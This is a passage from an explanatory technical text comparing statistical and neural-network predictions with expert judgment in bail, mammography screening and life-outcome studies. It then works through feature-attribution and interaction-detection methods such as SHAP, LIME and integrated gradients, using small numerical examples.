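The models beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the models or better. The models therefore did not owe their success to some subtle weighting in the experts' heads. Knowing which variables mattered, and in which direction, was enough. (The 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so it is a rough figure.)

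Bootstrapping can fail when the judge's deviations from the model contain useful information. Dawes knew of one published case in which judges did better than models of them. Bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies correctly for 74% of firms, while models of the officers were correct for 72%. A later analysis put the financial ratios on a better scale, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80% of the firms.

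A network that learns from radiologists' readings and then outperforms the radiologists may simply have averaged out their inconsistencies. A researcher can check this by fitting a simple model to the same readings, then comparing the predictions of the network and the simple model with the true outcomes. Only the network's additional accuracy over the simple model needs further explanation.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

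Human decisions sometimes determine which outcomes can be observed. In the United States, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges in New York City with an algorithm based on decision trees. The records show whether released defendants offended or missed their court date, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called **selective labels**.

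Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them offend. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would jail 10 of the defendants the judge released and release 10 of the 20 the judge jailed. If 6 of the 10 it would jail are among the 16 offenders, 10 offences remain among the other 70. The 10 it would release in their place could add anywhere from 0 to 10 offences. The algorithm's total therefore lies between 10 and 20, so we can't tell from the records whether it would do better or worse than the judge.

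Researchers can narrow this range by comparing lenient and strict judges. When courts assign cases almost at random, both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 20 offend, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 16 offend. The researcher takes the 90 released by the lenient judge and has the algorithm select the 10 with the highest predicted risk for jail. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judge, and all their outcomes are on record. If 7 of the algorithm's 10 are offenders, 13 offenders remain among those released, 3 fewer than under the strict judge. However, this test cannot evaluate the release of people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

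In the study's simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this from released defendants with similar records.

Such estimates can be too optimistic if judges know something that isn't in the records. For example, a judge may jail a defendant because he talked about leaving town, and that defendant is then riskier than a released one with the same file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data can then generally give only a range for the algorithm's performance. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, those jailed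 are no more likely to offend than those released, and that every kind of defendant has a real chance of release.

Another objection is that judges may have aims other than minimising the outcome the algorithm predicts. They might care most about violent crime, or about racial inequality, and would then look like poor predictors. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Holding the jailing rate fixed also prevents a judge's general strictness from being mistaken for poor prediction. The reply covers only the aims that the researchers could measure. If a judge releases a risky defendant because he would lose his job or leave his children alone if jailed, the release still counts as an error in the comparison.

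### Whether people decide better with a machine's help

A simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm, whereas real judges can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a trial that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score in each case. Randomisation also offers a way around selective labels. Suppose the groups with and without scores each have 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Because assignment was random, N is about the same in both groups.

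Without the score, the judge releases 80 without bail, and 64 of them stay out of trouble. With the score, the judge releases 78, and again 64 stay out of trouble. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who offends or by imposing bail on someone who would not have offended:

errors without the score = 16 + (N − 64)

errors with the score = 14 + (N − 64)

N is unknown, but subtracting one total from the other cancels it and shows that the score prevented two errors. In the actual trial, the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model made the decisions worse.

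This doesn't directly contradict the New York simulations, because the court was different and the risk score was a simple points system, not a model trained on the court's own records. But other courts have not seen large improvements either. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far.

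Breast screening has produced better results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, according to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

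The trial's main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but did not establish a reduction.

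The difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, also follows from these figures. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so the sensitivities are about 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76). Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Longer follow-up would help show how many of each there were.

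Results differ between trials partly because the trials compare different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, in which one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists (0.98 times). The review calculates an average effect across three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a German study of 463,094 women that also found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 without it). The study was not randomised, so the women whose images were read with AI may have differed from the others.

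None of these trials shows that the software recognises a sign of cancer that radiologists do not already know. It may have drawn their attention to familiar signs, or left them more time for difficult images. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the cancers that only the software flagged.

### Outcomes that complex models barely predict

In some fields the network's main competitor is a formula with only a few variables. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities. The data covered 4,242 families and included 12,942 variables, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the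 family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method, and the organisers tested every model on the same held-out families.

The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every family the average outcome:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors of the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly better than this simple model.

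Why did so much data help so little? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for reasons in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, using long interviews with 40 of the families and a standard way of dividing up prediction error. For a model f and features x, the average squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(x))²] = E[Var(Y | x)] + E[(f(x) − E[Y | x])²]

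The first part is the variation among families with identical features. No model can remove it without new features, because any model must give those families the same prediction. It comes partly from events after the last survey and from circumstances that the survey measured badly or never asked about. The second part is the gap between the model and the ideal prediction E[Y | x], which more data or a better method could reduce. The Challenge had about one family for every three variables, while Dawes estimated that ordinary regression needs 15 to 20 cases for each variable to predict better than equal weights.

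The low scores therefore show that a large data set and a flexible model may add little to what a few familiar variables already provide, not that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle. A researcher who compared a network only with the average, or only with people, could miss how little it added.

If a network beats both experts and simple formulas, that shows only that it predicts better. A model can identify defendants who are likely to miss their court date without indicating whether a reminder would get them there. A factor can also be a cause even if it predicts the outcome weakly. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises grades by 0.2 standard deviations and a coin toss decides which children receive it. Whether a child received tutoring would explain only about 1% of the variation in grades, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01.

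## Measuring how much each input drives a prediction

If a network predicts better than both specialists and a simple formula, the next step is to find out which features it relies on. Attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction, usually because they measure different quantities rather than because one of them is wrong. A researcher therefore has to decide what question to answer before choosing a method.

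A small function makes the differences easy to see:

f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2

Suppose we want to explain the output at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, which is 9. Most methods compare the case with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Here the baseline is x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, where the output is 0, so there are 9 units to divide between the two features. Of these, 2 come from x1 alone and 3 from x2 alone. The other 4 appear only when both features are present, and the function doesn't determine how to divide them.

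### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a network's accuracy depends on a feature across a whole data set. The researcher shuffles the feature's values among the cases, runs the network again, and sees how much the loss rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / loss with the original data

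A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if the model treats a feature as raising the outcome when the feature lowers it.

In the example, suppose the true outcome is f plus random noise with variance 10, and a network has learned f exactly. Let the features be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network's average squared error is then 10, all of it from noise. Shuffling x1 adds (2² + 4²) × 2 = 40 to the error, and shuffling x2 adds (3² + 4²) × 2 = 50. The ratios are 50/10 = 5 for x1 and 60/10 = 6 for x2.

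Shuffling either feature destroys the joint term, so both increases include the same 32 units of error. Shuffling both features independently therefore adds 58 units rather than 40 + 50 = 90, so these scores are not shares of a total.

The method takes little compute, since each shuffle needs one more pass through the data and no retraining. The researcher doesn't have to choose a baseline, because the replacement values come from other cases. But the method requires recorded outcomes, preferably for held-out cases, and it doesn't explain individual predictions.

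### Gradient saliency

The simplest measure for a single prediction is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Backpropagation, which calculates slopes for the weights during training, can also calculate them for every feature in one backward pass. The gradient requires no baseline. With images, researchers often display the slopes as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the steepest slopes.

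In the example, the slope in x1 is 2 + 4·x2 = 6 and the slope in x2 is 3 + 4·x1 = 7. Raising x1 by 0.01 would therefore raise the output by 0.06. The slopes do not show how much each input contributed to the output of 9, and they add up to 13 rather than 9.

A slope can also be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a network is already confident in a diagnosis, making an obvious tumour slightly larger may hardly change the output, so the tumour gets a small gradient.

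### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x, calculates the slopes along the way, and averages them. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by the change in that feature:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the example, both features equal α at each point on the line. The slope in x1 is therefore 2 + 4α, which averages 4, and the slope in x2 is 3 + 4α, which averages 5. The attributions are 4 and 5, so each feature gets half of the joint term. They add up to 9, the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline. This property, called **completeness**, can be used to check the calculation. A computer can average over only a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found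 that 20 to 300 usually brought the total within 5% of the right answer, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The result depends on the baseline. If we start from x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output at the baseline is 2, which leaves 7 units to explain. Since x1 does not change along the line, x2 gets all 7. Sarpong and Commey (2026) discuss a similar example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that both answers are valid, because each explains the difference from its own starting point.

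For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, because it contains no objects and should produce an output near zero. But a feature with the same value in the case and the baseline always gets zero credit, so a black pixel can never receive any, even if the network recognises a disease by a dark patch. Choosing a baseline is even harder for medical records, because a blood pressure of zero does not represent missing information. An average patient may be a better baseline.

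The method can reveal patterns that people would not have thought to look for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions mostly matched known rules, such as "how many" calling for a number, but some suggested a new rule based on the phrase "total number". They also showed that the network had learned a less useful correlation between the name "charles" and yes-or-no questions.

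### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create variants of the case by removing random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
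3. Run the network on every variant z to get its prediction f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a weighted sum g with a small number of parts, choosing g to make the total of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. The baseline is whatever replaces a removed part, such as a grey patch.

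The choice of σ can matter as much as the choice of baseline. The four variants in the example have outputs of 0 (both features removed), 2 (only x1 present), 3 (only x2 present) and 9 (both present). If σ is very large and the variants appear equally often, they all count the same. The fitted coefficients are then 4 and 5 with an intercept of −1, so the simple model predicts 8 when both features are present, while the network outputs 9. If σ is very small, the variant with both features removed hardly counts, and the coefficients approach 6 and 7, the same as the gradients. Values of σ in between give intermediate coefficients.

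LIME needs only the network's outputs, but many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of the input to explain a prediction from a model made of a thousand decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right for 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Explanations can therefore expose a shortcut that testing on a random held-out set misses. However, the parts of the input that LIME removes have to match what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro",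 they point out, no selection of image patches will explain why.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Applied to a prediction, his method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders:

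| Order | Change from adding x1 | Change from adding x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 2 | 7 |
| x2 first | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

For n features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

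In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine learning and usually measures contributions relative to the model's average prediction. They proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output being explained, an absent feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's attribution doesn't fall.

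For n features, an exact calculation covers 2ⁿ sets, which is over a million when n is 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggested Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum to a sample of the sets, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. In the example, these weights force the fit to give exactly 0 with no features and 9 with both. The closest such fit to the other two outputs, 2 and 3, has coefficients of 4 and 5. Even so, with 500 sampled sets and 100 background cases to fill in the absent features, explaining one prediction takes 50,000 runs of the network. A much faster exact method exists for decision trees.

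Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in this example but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 with a baseline of zero. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

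Requiring certain mathematical properties can narrow the choice without settling it. Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed a set of properties meant to single out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the result with four different sets of properties, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a restricted class of methods. None of these results determines which baseline is right.

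SHAP and permutation importance can also lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all. SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a network responds strongly to a feature that carries no information about the outcome, the feature will have large SHAP values but a permutation importance near zero, because shuffling it doesn't make the predictions worse.

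### Credit when features are correlated

So far, an absent feature has taken a single baseline value. SHAP more often averages the model's prediction over many values of that feature, and when features are correlated, the result depends on where those values come from.

Suppose a network computes f = x1 and ignores x2. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case we want to explain. If we know only x2, the expected output depends on how we draw x1. Drawing x1 independently of x2 gives an expected output of 0, the average of x1. Drawing it conditionally, from cases where x2 = 1, gives 0.9, the average of x1 among those cases.

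| Known features | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, x2 gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and x1 gets 1. With conditional draws, x2 gets ½ × (0.9 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.45 of the credit, and x1 gets the remaining 0.55, even though the network is the same and never uses x2.

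Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws and used independent ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent draws. They treat attribution as a causal question about the model, in which the inputs cause the output, however the real quantities they describe are causally related. To find an input's effect, one intervenes by setting its value and leaving the other inputs at their usual distribution. Setting x2 does not change x1, the only input the model uses, so the output stays the same. In their view, a method that credits an unused feature fails at its basic task.

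They also tested both options on linear models and found that independent draws came much closer to each feature's true contribution. But they defined that contribution as the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what independent draws give for a linear model. The experiment therefore illustrates their position without testing it.

Aas, Jullum and Løland defend conditional draws and develop better ways to estimate them. Independent draws can combine values that never occur together, such as the height of an adult and the weight of a baby. The network was not trained on such cases, so the attribution may depend on arbitrary behaviour. Conditional draws keep to realistic cases, but they require estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many features.

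To learn what the network uses, a researcher needs independent draws and some check that unrealistic combinations are not driving the result. Conditional draws show how much information a feature carries about the prediction, which may be more useful for deciding what to measure in future. In the example, both options give the two features a total credit of 1 but split it differently, so when several features measure nearly the same thing, reporting their combined credit may be safer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions when features are correlated, and makes a related case for attributing predictions to groups of features.

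Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling a feature breaks its connection to the others. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, about a third of the shuffled pairs will be further apart than 99.7% of the real pairs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raised this objection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues also consider methods that shuffle freely to be flawed. One alternative they propose is to replace a feature's values only with ones that are plausible given the other features.

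This changes what the score means. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise with variance 1, and the network has learned f = x1. Ordinary shuffling raises the squared error from 1 to 3. If the replacement values for x1 come from cases with the same x2, the error rises only to 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.38. The network depends entirely on x1 in both calculations, but the lower score measures only the information in x1 that x2 does not contain.

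### Whether the ranking survives retraining

Correlated features cause a second problem when a researcher treats an attribution as a finding about the data and not just about one network. For example, retraining a storm-prediction network from a different random start could reverse the ranking of the two barometers that always agree.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking method can avoid this while being faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model it describes, stable if retraining does not change it, and complete if it orders every pair of features. Suppose two equally good models rely on the barometers in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to put a different barometer on top for each model. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so the method can only keep it stable by declaring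 a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. Much of their analysis concerns boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains why these models are prone to unstable rankings. When an early tree happens to select one of several correlated features, it removes some of the signal that the others could have supplied. Changing the random seed or the depth of the trees can then swap the features' ranks with almost no effect on accuracy.

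Both papers recommend averaging SHAP values over many models. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging over 25 or more models reduces reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. The average better indicates which features help predict the outcome, but it doesn't describe any particular network. A hospital that wants to know why its own network flagged a patient needs the attributions for that network.

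Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature, rather than the average, among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. A lower limit well above 1 is strong evidence that models of that type need the feature to predict well. A range that includes 1 shows that some model predicts well without relying on it. They worked out how to calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but not for neural networks. For those, researchers can only compare the networks they have trained.

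### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive attribution does not necessarily mean that a higher value of the feature would raise the output, nor does an attribution of zero necessarily mean that the network ignores the feature. The paper cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect on estimated survival.

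Two functions of a single feature are enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the case be x = 1:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 2x up to x = 2/3, and 2 − x after that

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from its value in the case increases A and decreases B. The attribution depends on the total change from the baseline to the case, which does not determine how the function responds to small changes near the case.

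The theorem extends this to networks with many features, under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and **linear**. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the researcher is asking about.
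- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and differently elsewhere. Moderately large networks with ReLU units satisfy this for the simple behaviours that usually matter, such as rising, falling or staying flat.

Suppose a researcher has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The rule has some chance of being right for the rising model it handles worst, and some chance of being right for the falling model it handles worst. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so without further assumptions, no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true of deciding whether the network responds to a feature at all.

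Some papers describe the theorem incorrectly. Caraker and colleagues, for example, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, or to gradients, which reliably show whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes.

Attribution methods might still work better on networks trained on real data than the worst-case guarantee suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They varied each feature directly, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to measure its effect on the network's output, then checked whether the attributions predicted that effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some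 of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

These experiments tested whether attributions predict the effect of a moderate change near the case. The results are evidence against the common practice of using SHAP and integrated gradients to predict such effects. They do not mean that the attributions are wrong, because both methods measure the difference from a baseline.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found problems when it applied SHAP to internal features, the patterns that a network computes from its inputs. The rankings often disagreed with the features' measured effects on the output. When the researchers inserted a signal of positive or negative sentiment, SHAP identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the signal, the AUC was only 0.52 in one test and 0.51 in another, probably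 because a deletion changes many features slightly and leaves no single one with a large attribution. A low SHAP score is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a feature.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether raising a patient's blood pressure would raise the predicted risk, one can enter a few higher values and look at the output. Two runs, one at x = 1 and one at x = 1.1, would distinguish A from B in the example above.

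They also calculate how many runs are enough. Assume that the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature. The researcher wants to detect an effect of at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ, and tries n random values in that range. The chance of detecting the effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% for ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs. This is feasible for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching every group of pixels in an image.

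Researchers rarely want to know about single pixels. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that a meaningful pattern of many pixels can contribute a lot to a prediction even if each pixel contributes very little. They start from features that people have labelled, such as fluid in the lungs or a bird's wing colour, and use statistical tests to infer which of them cause the network's prediction. The resulting explanation is in familiar terms, but it can only include features that someone thought to label, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to find a new pattern.

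A researcher can still use attributions to choose a few candidate features, then test each one by changing it directly. The table lists each method with the question researchers can use it to answer.

| Method | Question it can answer | What it compares with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the network's accuracy on this data set depend on the feature? | The same cases with the feature shuffled | One pass through the data per shuffle |
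| Gradient saliency | How quickly does the output change if the feature changes very slightly? | No baseline | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a chosen baseline divide among the features along a straight line? | One chosen input | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| LIME | Which parts of this case matter most in a simple model of the network's nearby behaviour? | Variants with parts removed | Often thousands of runs |
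| SHAP with independent draws | How much does each input the network uses move this prediction away from the average? | Values from other cases | 2ⁿ sets of features if exact, often thousands of runs if sampled |
| SHAP with conditional draws | How much does knowing each feature change the prediction we would expect? | Cases that match on the known features | As above, plus an estimate of how the features depend on one another |
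| Direct queries | Does the output rise, fall or stay the same when this feature changes within a stated range? | The same case with the feature changed | A few runs for one feature, many more for a group |

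## Finding inputs that matter only in combination

Attribution methods give each feature its own number, which can hide an effect that appears only when two features occur together. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) describes a medical example, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria, which is caused by a genetic predisposition and the amino acid phenylalanine in food together, but by neither alone. Someone searching a network for new patterns would want to find such combinations without having to guess them first.

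### Measuring an interaction

Write f(1,0) for the output when x1 has its value from the case we want to explain and x2 has its baseline value, and similarly for the other combinations. The interaction between the two features is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between x1 and x2 is how much the effect of x1 changes when x2 moves from its baseline to its actual value. For f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1, it is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4, which is the joint term that attribution methods have to divide between the features. For the staircase lamp with two switches, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

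*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual reading of the sign: positive means that the features reinforce each other, and negative means that they are redundant. But Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that a negative value can also mean something quite different. Imagine one alarm that sounds if either of two sensors is triggered, and another that sounds only if both are. Both sensors of the first alarm are triggered, but only sensor A of the second. If all four combinations of sensor readings are equally common, the expected outputs are:

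| Known readings | Either-sensor alarm, both triggered | Both-sensor alarm, only A triggered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |

B makes A unnecessary in the either-sensor alarm, but prevents A from having any effect in the both-sensor alarm. Oh distinguishes the two by also checking what B does alone: it raises the output in the first alarm and lowers it in the second. In tests on functions with known logic, this method identified such cases with about 75% accuracy, while the interaction values alone never did.

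### Reading interactions from a network

Two features can interact only if their influences meet at some hidden unit, because a network adds up whatever reaches the output separately. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) used this fact to develop neural interaction detection, a method described in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method multiplies the smaller of the two features' absolute weights by the total strength of the unit's connections to the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over all the units. In the lamp network with output h1 − 2·h2, every first-layer weight is 1, so the score is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

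The score requires no extra runs of the network, but it has no sign and doesn't measure the size of the interaction, which is −2 for the lamp. It can also be positive when there is no interaction. For example, the function max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1 − x2) always equals x1 + x2, yet the pair scores 2. Tsang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. They are more concerned about correlated features, which can create false interactions or hide real ones, and about overlapping pairs, which the method often wrongly merges into one larger interaction. The method works only for plain layered networks, not those with convolutions or attention, which are common in image and language models.

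Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, works for any architecture. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to find the attribution of feature i and then to find how much feature j contributed to that attribution:

Γij = (xi − x′i)·(xj − x′j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + αβ·(x − x′)) dα dβ, for α and β from 0 to 1

The second derivative measures how quickly the slope in one feature changes with the other. In the example it is 4 everywhere, and αβ averages ¼, so Γ12 = 1. Γ21 is also 1, and the method assigns 3 and 4 to the individual features. The four values correctly add up to 9, but the method assigns the pair only 2 of the 4 units that depend on both features. A researcher therefore can't compare these values directly with the interaction defined above.

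In one demonstration, two language models classified the sentiment of the sentence "this movie was not bad". The model that correctly labeled it positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", even though "bad" is a negative word. The other model labeled the sentence negative, and most of its interactions were negative.

Integrated Hessians would detect no interactions in a network with ReLU units, because such a network is made of linear pieces, whose second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which requires no retraining. The method still measures interactions only between pairs of features, and it assigns no interactions to a feature that equals its baseline value.

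A third approach extends Shapley values to pairs. The **Shapley interaction index** calculates the four-term difference for features i and j with different sets S of other features present, and averages the results:

φij = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)! × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

With only two features, this gives 4 for the example. If we add a third feature and the term 6·x1·x2·x3, the interaction between x1 and x2 is 4 without x3 and 10 with it. The index averages these to 7, which doesn't reveal that a third feature is involved. An index for triples also exists, but with many features, calculating any of these indices exactly is as impractical as calculating ordinary Shapley values. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampling version would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 predictions from a network with 500 features.

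### Searching through the combinations

A thousand features form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. At 100 runs per second, running the network once for each triple would take 19 days, and that would explain only one prediction.

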